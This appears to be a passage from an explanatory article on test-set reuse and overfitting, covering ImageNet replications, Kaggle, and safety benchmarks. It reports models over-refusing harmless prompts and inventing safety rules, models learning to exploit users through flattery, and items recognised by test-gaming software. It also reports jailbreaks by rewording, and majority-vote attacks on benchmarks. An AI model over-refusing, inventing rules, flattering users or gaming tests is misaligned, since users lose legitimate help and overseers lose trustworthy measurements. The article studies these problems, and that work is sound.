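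| Items | Looks | Noisy scores | A new slice per look | Ladder | Pass or fail only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 62 | 32 | 44 | 9 |
| 300 | 100 | over 100 | over 100 | 50 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 11 | 5.5 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 73 | 16 | 2.2 |

(Margins in percentage points.)

With 300 items, the methods that return scores guarantee nothing useful. With 10,000 items and ten looks, the best of them gives a margin of 5.5 points, which is too wide to tell a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 5%. Splitting the test set into slices also beats the noisy method at ten looks. Rogers and colleagues found the same in many settings, and consider it a major reason these techniques are so little used in practice.

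Better mathematics probably won't narrow the error margins for noisy scores by much. Rogers and colleagues built a deliberately hostile series of queries for a test with 5,000 items, and it produced an error within a factor of 2.5 of their bound even at 50,000 queries. Narrower margins require assuming a less hostile developer or revealing less about the test.

A test set can be reused many more times if each result reveals less. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose that a holdout set should report only whether a hypothesis passed. If a developer stops at the first pass, every earlier result was "fail", so they could have built the same k-th model without the test by assuming that the first k − 1 had failed. The ordinary bound for k fixed candidates therefore applies, even though the developer saw each result before making the next attempt.

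A safety test might require zero failures to pass. If a developer makes up to 100 attempts at a 300-item test, learns only that each one failed, and stops at the first clean pass, the 95% upper bound on the passing model's true failure rate is 2.5%, compared with 1% for a single attempt. The bound no longer holds if anyone looks up which items the earlier models failed.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, extend this to searches that continue after a pass. Their method, REUSE, compares candidate changes to an AI system with the current version and returns only which change, if any, it accepted. After p acceptances in t − 1 rounds with K candidates each, the number of possible histories is:

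C(t − 1, p)·K^p

Here C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds in which a change was accepted. REUSE divides the allowed 5% error among all these histories, so it requires more evidence as the search goes on.

### Tests with several criteria

A safety test usually produces several scores. Chen and colleagues' search agents, for example, had several benchmarks to improve at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that having several scores weakens the protection the Ladder offers. Few submissions set a record when there is one overall score, but if users can weight several criteria as they like, a model can be the best under one weighting and not under another. Many more submissions then count as records, and each one reveals something about the test items.

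Allouah and Duchi prove that for a fixed number of criteria, the number of items needed grows like log k. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the requirement jumps to √k, which is equivalent to the n² limit. This is true even if the developer learns only which model is approximately best. Reaching √k with so few criteria depends on allowing arbitrary weightings. If developers compare models on one criterion at a time, the requirement reaches √k only with about k criteria.

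They also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they picked two models with complementary errors and created thousands of random "routers", rules that decide which of the two models answers each prompt. They then combined the routers that looked good into a final router by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a score only when it set a new overall record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's scores on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one.

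On HELM Lite, a benchmark with ten tasks, the final router ranked first on the reused items but not on the held-back items in 0.8% of trials under the first condition and 99.2% under the second. Averaged over the four benchmarks, these rates were 49% and 95%. The attack used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

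### Developers who aren't attackers

Sun and colleagues ran a more ordinary search. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest types. The simplest strategy was to accept whichever change scored best on a fixed set of 2,000 test items. Over 30 runs, the test overstated the final improvement by an average of 0.4 points, when the true improvement was 7.0 points. With the same number of submissions, the majority-vote attack would gain about 26 points on a test of that size.

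The individual decisions were less reliable than the final result. Of roughly 390 changes that this strategy accepted, 75 brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 items. REUSE accepted far fewer changes, all of which brought improvement on that set, and ended with the same true improvement. This experiment is a fairly mild test of reuse, because the language model got its detailed feedback from a separate development set and the reused items influenced it only through which changes were accepted.

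Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason ordinary reuse does so little harm is that an analyst who uses the holdout set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is in effect running the Ladder by hand. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) mentions another possible explanation, that developers explore fewer distinct hypotheses than they run tests. This is consistent with scores being inflated less among variants that fail on the same prompts.

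The majority-vote attack also requires separate control over the answer to each item, which a developer usually can't get by changing a training recipe, though software that recognises test items can provide it. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) proves that if the programs in a search can identify individual test items, knowing only which of two programs scored higher is enough to inflate the final score at the rate the theory allows. A language model that has come across the test scenarios, or close copies of them, might meet that condition.

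### Where safety tests depart from the theory

All these guarantees assume that the test items are independent draws from a defined population. A team writing honeypots writes the scenarios it can think of, which are not a random sample of all the ways an AI system could misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues had three honeypots. Running each of them thousands of times would measure behaviour in those three very precisely, but for predicting behaviour in a fourth, n would still not be much larger than three. REUSE also requires the test to be independent of the starting model, which is doubtful for a well-known public test.

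Thresholdout needs a training score comparable to the holdout score. In its usual setting, the two sets are random halves of the same data. To test transfer, a developer deliberately chooses training data unlike the test data, so the two scores may differ by more than the threshold even without overfitting. Every check against the holdout would then use up some of the budget. A team could avoid this by writing a large pool of scenarios and randomly assigning half to training, but the test would no longer show transfer to unfamiliar situations.

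The theory's most serious mismatch with practice is its assumption that developers see only a number or a single bit. A score on a 300-item test carries about 8 bits, since it can take 301 values, while a list of which items failed can carry up to 300 bits. A transcript reveals the full content of a test item, which differential privacy is designed to hide.

The bit-counting formula gives a 300-item test a margin of 100 percentage points after about 860 bits, or roughly 110 characters of plain text. A 10,000-item test reaches that margin after about 3,600 characters, which is shorter than many single transcripts. The formula assumes the developer could use every bit to fit the test, whereas a person who reads a transcript and then writes a general training document uses very little of it that way. Even so, a developer who has read transcripts can no longer rely on any of these guarantees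 and has to measure how far the score has drifted.

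## Did years of reuse make ImageNet and other benchmark scores misleading?

After several benchmarks had been used heavily for years, researchers built new test sets for them and ran existing models on the new sets. The models usually scored lower, sometimes by more than ten percentage points, but reuse of the old tests seems to explain little of the drop.

### Rebuilding two test sets

The standard version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 very small images in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on both for almost a decade. ImageNet also has a test set with secret labels, but most papers report results on the validation set, and many use it to choose settings. Recht and colleagues therefore modeled their new ImageNet test set on the validation set.

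For CIFAR-10, the researchers returned to the collection of 80 million images that the originals came from. They matched the mix of search keywords within each category. The most common keyword for airplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber". One researcher picked about 9,000 candidates under the original labelling instructions, and another removed unclear ones. They then sampled 2,000 of the remaining images, leaving out near-duplicates of images already in CIFAR-10.

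For ImageNet, they downloaded 208,145 candidate images from the photo site Flickr, mostly from the year after the original collection ended. They sorted the images by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might depend on models trained on ImageNet. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 images and ticked the ones that showed a given class, such as an English foxhound. The share of workers who tick an image is its selection frequency.

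The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so the same workers rated old and new images. For each category, the team sampled ten new images with roughly the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones. They checked all 10,000 by eye before running any model on them.

### Lower scores in almost the same order

Recht and colleagues tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet, and every model did worse on the new images. On CIFAR-10, scores fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. An earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), had reported drops of 4 to 10 points. On ImageNet, the neural networks lost between 10.3 and 13.6 points, which Recht and colleagues summarise as 11% to 14%.

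| Benchmark | Model | Old test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (weakest) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

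Sampling error on the new tests is only about one point either way, so chance can't explain drops this large. Yet the rankings hardly changed, and no model moved more than five places. The new scores also followed the old ones closely along a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

### Why the slope matters

Later models come from more tuning on the same test images. If that tuning had produced much adaptive overfitting, later models should lose more accuracy on new images than earlier ones, and the slope of the fitted line should be below one. If a quarter of all progress on ImageNet came from fitting the old validation images, for example, a rise from 60% to 80% on the old test would bring only 15 points on the new one, rather than the 22 points given by the fitted line.

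The slope test has two weaknesses. One, which Recht and colleagues acknowledge, is that reuse might have caused a drop of about the same number of points for every model. This would lower the line without changing its slope.

The other is that a new test measures the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap together. If the new images are harder, and better models lose less accuracy on them, the shrinking distribution gap could hide a growing adaptivity gap.

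There is a simple reason to expect the distribution gap to shrink. Recht and colleagues describe a model in which the difficulty τ of an image follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy on the whole test is then:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Raising the average difficulty μ lowers the number inside the outer brackets by the same amount for every classifier. But accuracy falls by far fewer percentage points for a classifier close to 100%, where the curve Φ is nearly flat.

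A uniform shift that lowers the weakest CIFAR-10 model from 83.3% to 67.9% would lower the best one from 98.4% to 95.0%. Harder images alone would therefore produce a slope well above one on CIFAR-10, so a slope of one is the wrong baseline there. The best model actually scored 95.5%, so it shows no extra loss even against the stricter baseline.

On ImageNet, the same calculation starting from AlexNet predicts a score of 73.7% for the best model, which actually scored 72.2%. A growing adaptivity gap could explain the 1.5-point shortfall, but so could sampling error or new images that vary more in difficulty than the old ones.

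### Swapping test images with training images

Recht and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on the first weakness. They moved the old test images into the training data, held out an equal number of the original training images, and retrained the models with their usual settings. If researchers had fitted those settings to the old test images, the models should do worse on the newly held-out images than they had on the old ones.

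Models scored about the same on five other splits of the data as on the old tests, but lower on the new tests. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network scored 93.6% on the old test, between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five splits, and 84.9% on the new test. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's five best guesses included the right label 92.5% of the time on the old validation set, about 92.6% on all five splits, and 84.7% on the new test.

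This is better evidence than the slope against a constant loss from reuse, because it compares old test images with others collected at about the same time, but it covers only four models. Researchers also look at how well a model learns its training images when they choose settings, so those images aren't entirely free of influence either.

Other explanations also accounted for little of the drop. Near-duplicates between the original CIFAR-10 training and test sets could account for less than one percentage point. Tuning a VGG network's settings on the new test set raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

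### A flaw in the new ImageNet test

That leaves the difficulty of the images. From the same pool of Flickr candidates, Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet tests with stricter rules about which images to include:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
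| The ten most-selected images in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, even though the images in all three tests were correctly labelled. This made the main result more puzzling, because the matched images should have been slightly easier than the old ones, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a bias in how the new images had been matched to the old ones. Only about ten workers rated each image, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. The Flickr pool contained many poor images, and some got high frequencies by luck. The old ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, so an old image with a middling frequency was more likely to have been unlucky. As a result, when an old image and a new one had the same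 measured frequency, the new one was usually worse. Picking the best-scoring model on a noisy test has the same problem, because some of its high score may be luck.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a simplified model. Suppose true selection frequencies follow the distribution Beta(α + 1, β) for ImageNet and Beta(α, β) for the Flickr pool, and n workers rate each image. The matched test is then a mixture:

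n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr distribution

With α = β = 2 and 10 workers, 29% of the matched test is effectively a sample from the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9%.

The team then collected 40 new ratings per image. In these ratings, the old images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the matched images 80.7%. The team also found the bias in the original ratings. When they matched images using five ratings per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop increased from 12 points to 14.

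To estimate the drop without this bias, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the new images to match the selection frequencies of the old ones. Reweighting with the 40 ratings reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The jackknife, a standard correction for the remaining noise, brought it to 4.6, and a statistical model of the noise brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

Nobody has fully explained those last 3.6 points. Adaptive overfitting could account for some of them, but so could two biases that Engstrom and colleagues name and could not correct. First, some workers tick images more readily than others, which adds noise that the Engstrom model leaves out. Second, workers' standards may have changed between the two collections. If so, the old images would be easier, because they met both standards and the new ones met only the later one. Reuse can therefore explain at most a few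 points of the original drop, unless some other difference made the new images easier.

The correction also weakens the slope test. The slope falls from 1.13 to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09. At the low end of 0.92, about 2 of the 26 points of progress from AlexNet to the best model would not have carried over to new images. The ImageNet study rules out overfitting as the source of most of the field's progress, but not a gap of a point or two.

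### Tests with little or no change in the data

Collecting new images years later always risks changing what the test measures. Kaggle competitions largely avoid this problem because the site usually splits one test set at random into public and private parts. Contestants submit answers for both without knowing which items belong to which part. The difference between the public and private scores is therefore a direct estimate of the adaptivity gap.

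Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In nearly all of the 34 they examined most closely, which used plain accuracy, improvements on the public part of the test set came with equal improvements on the private part. One speech recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items. A deliberate attack would need far fewer submissions to overfit the public part, yet the leading submissions tended to do slightly better on the private part.

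Some overfitting appeared near the top of the rankings. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the public scores of the top 10% of submissions were about one percentage point higher than their private scores. In three of the four largest accuracy contests, the leading submissions had more large gaps between public and private scores than expected by chance. Roelofs and colleagues warn that this calculation treats submissions as independent when many were probably similar, and that in very large tests even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

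Five accuracy competitions had much larger average gaps. One had a split that wasn't random, and another took its roughly 4,000 items from only seven people. The other three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues exclude these five as outliers and suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. Excluding them is fair when judging whether large competitions are reliable. But theory predicts the most overfitting on small tests, and with so few items it is hard to tell overfitting from noise. The reassuring result is therefore weak evidence about tests the size of most safety tests.

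MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, allows another comparison with very little change in the data. Its original test set had 60,000 digits, but the official test uses only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. *Cold Case* (2019) describes how researchers traced the digits to their source at the US standards agency NIST and reconstructed the missing ones. The reconstructed digits form a second test from the original collection, and for 25 years nobody could have tuned on them. Error rates on these digits differed slightly from the official ones, but the ranking of methods remained broadly reliable.

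Results on text are similar. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) tested existing models on four new sets of questions for SQuAD, a benchmark in which models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. It found no evidence of adaptive overfitting on the set that used new Wikipedia passages. The other three sets used newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Models scored lower on these, by amounts that depended heavily on the source of the text, while people answered about equally well on all four sets.

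### Why was there so little overfitting?

The worst-case theory allows far more overfitting than any of these studies found. One possible explanation is Blum and Hardt's idea that researchers run the Ladder by hand. Recht and colleagues suggest another, that ordinary training may produce too narrow a range of models to overfit the test. Their data favoured neither explanation.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops the idea of a narrow range by considering how similar models are. Two models are 85% similar if they are both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Two models that were each 76% accurate and made their mistakes independently would be only about 64% similar. Chance creates smaller differences between the scores of similar models, as it does for variants that fail on the same prompts.

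The paper found that image classifiers are highly similar and showed, in theory and in experiments, that this similarity allows a test set to be reused more before models overfit to it. Similar models can still differ in accuracy, by up to 15 points if they are 85% similar, so there is room for progress. High accuracy also limits how much models can differ, since two models that each fail on 5% of items can disagree about at most 10% of them. The study doesn't establish why the models are so similar or whether the same holds outside image classification.

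A test with many possible answers per item is also harder to exploit. In the majority-vote attack on 1,000 yes/no items, 400 random submissions raised the score from 50% to 69%. With 1,000 possible labels per item, a random submission gets about one item right, so its score gives very little information about any particular label. An attacker who works out each label separately could raise the score from 0.1% to only about 1% with 400 such submissions.

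*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proves limits on how much k submissions can overfit a test set with n items and m classes. Having more classes protects against overfitting more than the extra information in each label would suggest, since a label chosen from 1,000 classes takes only about ten times as many bits as a yes/no answer. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible for any k, n and m.

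These limits assume that the attacker knows nothing about the right answers. If a good classifier has already narrowed an image down to two breeds of dog, labeling that image is almost a yes/no question. A safety test that grades each response as safe or unsafe has only two classes.

Neither similarity nor the number of classes can fully explain the lack of overfitting. In the Kaggle study, the 40 competitions scored by AUC, a metric normally used for two-class tasks, also showed little sign of it. Contestants in the study also used a wide range of methods. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that it was easier to make real progress in these competitions than to overfit substantially. That may depend on how much room for improvement a task still has.

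### Language models and private tests

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, so a public benchmark can end up in their training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) examined whether this had happened with GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. People wrote a new set, GSM1k, to match its style and difficulty.

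Some families of models did consistently worse on the new problems than on GSM8k, while many of the strongest models did about equally well on both. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems word for word also tended to have larger gaps between their two scores. This suggests contamination, since choosing models by their scores would not by itself teach them the wording of the problems.

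*Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that language models are overfitted to benchmarks more generally, citing how quickly they reach top scores on new tests despite basic limitations. But fast-rising scores could also reflect real improvement on a narrow task, as they largely did on ImageNet. The paper also cites a study in which performance doubled after models trained on the benchmarks' own practice questions, and another that found many public datasets in the training data of models such as GPT-4. Both findings concern training data, and neither shows that developers overfitted by looking at test results.

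Selecting models by their test results is a clearer problem on Chatbot Arena, a public site that rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a small group of companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, benefited from being able to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 64% of votes against the lower-rated model. The site's organisers publicly disputed the findings and objected to the simulation.

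The size of the effect depends on how much the versions differ. With 3,000 votes per model, chance moves a rating by about 6 points, so the best of ten identical models would lead by only about 10. For the best of ten versions to gain 100 points, their ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, and most of that would have to come from real differences in how much voters like them. In that case, a company that publishes its most popular version has found a model that voters do prefer, though it had nine more tries than a competitor who could submit only one.

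*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports experiments on the real site in which submitting several versions raised the best score even when the models were identical or nearly identical. When the models are identical, the gain is due to luck. The site could remove this gain by rating each published model only on votes cast after the company chose it, because those votes couldn't have influenced the choice. This rating would still favour companies that had tuned their models to the voters' tastes.

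## Do the findings on ImageNet apply to safety tests?

Years of reuse caused little overfitting to ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images and 1,000 possible labels. Its users mainly wanted to know which model was better. A typical safety test has a few hundred prompts and two outcomes, and developers use it to support a claim about how often a model misbehaves. Most of these differences make the ImageNet result less reassuring for safety tests, though a few make it more reassuring.

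### Fewer items and fewer looks

The safety sets that Wang and colleagues used range from 100 prompts (JBB-Behaviours) to 9,756 (WildChat). Some sets hold less information than their size suggests. AdvBench has 520 prompts, but *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of them were nearly identical to another prompt in the set.

On the other hand, a safety team usually runs its test fewer times than researchers have run models on ImageNet. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* mentions hundreds of published results on ImageNet's 50,000 images and estimates that tuning added thousands more queries. One team might run its safety test dozens or hundreds of times.

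Testing fewer variants doesn't make up for using a small test, because how much luck inflates the best score depends much more on the number of items than on the number of variants. The table shows how much luck alone would raise the best score among several equally good models if their errors were independent. It assumes an error rate of 24% on ImageNet and 10% on the safety tests.

| Test | Items | Models compared | Expected lead of the best score, in points |
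|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0.7 |
| WildChat | 9,756 | 50 | 0.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 50 | 1.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 50 | 3.8 |
| JBB-Behaviours | 100 | 50 | 6.8 |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* calculates that researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet, if they chose them all before seeing any results, and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. But on a safety test with only 100 prompts, the measured failure rate of a single model whose true rate is 10% will be off by more than one point about 60% of the time.

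Public safety tests may also have been used more often than any one team knows. According to Golchin and Wetter, over 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench and the main datasets derived from them. Citing a dataset doesn't necessarily mean running a test on it, but developers who count only their own runs may underestimate how often these datasets have been used.

### Two outcomes, but no secret answers

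*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Such tests lack the protection that ImageNet gets from its many classes. In *The advantages of multiple classes*, the best deliberate attack on ImageNet gained only about 3 points with 5,000 queries. A majority-vote attack that started from random answers to 50,000 yes/no items would gain about 10 points with 5,000 queries.

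However, these attacks work by recovering secret labels, and developers already know the right response to a harmful request. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score even if its developer has never looked at the test, which is why developers also test for over-refusal, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A developer can learn from a safety test which situations it contains and which of them the model handles badly. The number of outcomes therefore matters less than what the developer does with that knowledge.

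### Repairing the failures that a test reveals

Most ImageNet research kept the same training images and changed the model's architecture or the training procedure. These changes affect predictions on thousands of images at once, so it is hard to use them to correct one particular error. Safety staff can target a single failure by reading the transcript, working out what went wrong and writing training examples that address it. They can then run the test again.

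How much of the improvement is real depends on how well the repair generalises. Suppose a model fails 12 of 300 prompts, or 4%, and the failures have eight separate causes. Two causes account for three failures each, and the other six for one each. The developer fixes all eight causes completely but changes nothing else, and the score on the test falls to zero. Causes too rare to have appeared in the test are still there. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard way of estimating how common unseen types are, gives their combined share of all cases:

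remaining failure rate ≈ causes seen exactly once / number of prompts = 6/300 = 2%

The true failure rate has fallen from 4% to about 2%, but the test shows 0% after its results have been looked at only once. The usual upper bound of 1% for zero failures on 300 prompts no longer applies. If each of the 12 failures had its own cause, the estimated true rate would stay at 4%, and the repair would have made almost no difference outside the test. If two common causes explained all 12, the estimate would be close to zero, and almost all of the improvement would be real. Actual repairs may do better than this model predicts if they also fix related problems, or worse if they fix only failures on the exact wording in the test.

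Wang and colleagues provide a partial example. They ran an untrained version of their method on a range of tests and found that it refused too many harmless requests and sometimes invented safety rules it hadn't looked up. They then trained models with a reward for answering harmless prompts and a penalty for invented rules, and ran the same tests again. The harmless training prompts came from OR-Bench-80k, which belongs to the same project as one of the tests, OR-Bench-Hard.

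On OR-Bench-Hard, the smallest model's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 79% to 6%, well below the original model's 20%. Refusals also fell on the other four over-refusal tests but stayed above the original model's level. On XSTest, for example, they fell from 10.4% to 7.6%, compared with 3.2% for the original. A developer who used only OR-Bench-Hard would conclude that the finished model was less prone to over-refusal than the original, even though it refused more often on the other four tests. The similar training prompts could explain this pattern even if the team had never looked at OR-Bench-Hard beforehand, so it isn't proof of adaptive overfitting. But a team that picks its training data in response to a bad test score can easily produce the same pattern.

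Data targeted at a test doesn't always work, even on that test. The first honeypot-like dataset that Kutasov and colleagues tried only modestly improved results on the honeypots.

### Rankings and absolute rates

The most reassuring result from ImageNet was that models kept almost the same order on the new images, so someone who had used the old test to choose between two models would usually have chosen the better one. But scores fell by more than ten points, and a safety claim is usually about the score itself. For example, "The model never resorts to blackmail" is a claim about how often the model does so, and it can be false even if the model blackmails less often than all its competitors.

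A small drop in accuracy can also be a large increase in the failure rate. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points on the new images, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. Harder images may explain the whole increase, but the old error rate was still far too low as an estimate for new images collected in much the same way.

The ImageNet evidence is also too imprecise to show whether adaptive overfitting distorts low failure rates. Adaptive overfitting could have caused an error of one or two percentage points without being detected, which hardly matters for a model with 80% accuracy. But if a developer reports a 1% failure rate, an error of that size would mean that the true rate is 2% or 3%.

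*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 language models on paraphrased questions from six capability benchmarks. As in the ImageNet findings, the models' accuracy declined significantly but their ranking stayed relatively stable.

Safety rankings may be less dependable. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts with different levels of risk. The model that best distinguished these levels ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. This flaw lies in what the refusal rate measures, so it would exist even on a new test.

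A model's rank on one safety test may also fail to predict other kinds of misbehaviour. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 open models with feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice or flattery. The models' earlier scores on most safety benchmarks did not predict how far they would learn to exploit those users. Scores for resisting sycophancy did predict this in a setting where the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear. With only 11 models, the study could have missed weaker relationships. ImageNet rankings only had to carry over to new photographs of the same 1,000 categories, which is much easier.

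### Scores near zero

The best ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested still got 17% of the old images wrong, so the test could still distinguish good models from better ones. Safety tests with many perfect scores, such as JBB-Behaviours, can no longer do this. For the smallest model in Wang and colleagues' study, JBB-Behaviours scores didn't distinguish a one-sentence safety reminder from the full training method, although the two scored 46% and 96% on WildJailbreak.

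Once every variant has a perfect score, picking the best scorer is the same as picking at random, so reusing the test can't inflate the score further. But the test can no longer show whether a new variant is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous. On a test of 100 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing them all, and one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence for telling the two models apart, even though the first fails ten times as often.

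A low failure rate limits how much overfitting can distort the score in absolute terms, since a score can't understate a true rate of 1% by more than one percentage point. An error of that size may not matter for mildly rude answers, but it would for sabotage by a model that handles millions of tasks.

### No agreed source of new items

Recht and colleagues could draw new ImageNet images from Flickr, but most safety tests have no comparable source of new items. A team can write more prompts in the style of an old test, but it can't draw a random sample of all harmful requests because nobody has a list of them.

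Developers of safety tests don't always agree on what to include either. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five of them. One, who worked on mental health, reported that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. The developers in industry based their own safety decisions on internal tests, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews can't establish how common these views are, but they show why two careful teams could build quite different "fresh" versions of the same test.

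The mix of prompts also affects what a score means in practice. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each failure rate by how common that type of request is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that type

Yu and colleagues apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using real conversations from WildChat. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But requests for sexual content were far more common. By the formula, unrefused requests about self-harm would make up about 0.001% of all requests and unrefused requests for sexual content about 0.9%, or about 800 times as many. (Yu and colleagues print 0.12% for sexual content, which doesn't match their inputs.) A fresh test with a different mix of requests could therefore give a very different overall failure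 rate, even if the model behaved the same way on each type.

Automatically generated tests partly avoid this problem. If a program creates scenarios by filling in a template, the population is everything the program can produce, so a developer can draw new items from it at any time. But the result applies only to scenarios from that template.

### What happens when researchers reword safety prompts

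Safety test scores have dropped much more in recent experiments than ImageNet scores did. Golchin and Wetter reworded harmful requests to remove the alarming vocabulary while keeping the intent. Across ten models, the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench. Both researchers work at Labelbox, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in finding that existing datasets are poor.

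Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, compared how models' safety and capability changed when prompts were converted into an artificial form of text that preserves their meaning. They got models to work with this form, then gave them the same tasks in ordinary and artificial text. Each test had 100 items. With the artificial text, Gemini 3 Flash lost at most 7.3 points on three capability tests, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 12%.

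Some models had learned the new form from data that included harmful examples, which could have weakened their safety training. But a version of Llama 3 that learned it from harmless text alone still saw its rate rise from 1.7% to 40%. The contrast between safety and capability didn't hold for every model. One small model lost almost all its mathematical ability under the new form, and another was already so unsafe that its rate barely changed.

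A model whose developers had never run AdvBench could show the same pattern if its safety training consisted mostly of blunt requests in ordinary language, so these results don't prove that developers have overfitted to AdvBench. Rewording the requests changes the kind of case being tested, so at least part of the increase comes from the distribution gap. To isolate adaptive overfitting, researchers would need to test models on new requests in the same blunt style as the old ones. If models refused those just as reliably, the old scores would be accurate for blunt requests, even if they predicted behaviour on other requests poorly.

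The size of the increase also suggests that selection wasn't the main cause. If Gemini 3 Flash had a true failure rate of 43% on ordinary prompts, the best of 50 equally safe variants would still fail about 32% of a 100-item test, far above 2.3%. Reuse could have contributed indirectly, since developers who keep whatever scores well on AdvBench will tend to favour training that teaches models to spot blunt wording. These experiments can't measure that effect because they don't compare models with different testing histories.

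### When the ImageNet result would carry over

There is good reason to expect less overfitting than the worst case, because training methods often score so differently that luck hardly affects the choice between them. On WildJailbreak, the smallest model in Wang and colleagues' study scored 27% without any safety measures and 96% with the full method, a gap far larger than selection could plausibly produce on 2,000 prompts.

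The variants a safety team compares are also likely to be similar, because they usually start from the same model. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that accounting for similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models on ImageNet with the same guarantee. Variants of one language model could well be more alike than ImageNet models are. But targeted repair undermines this protection, because a repaired model may behave almost exactly like its predecessor on new prompts and differ mainly on the test prompts that its predecessor failed.

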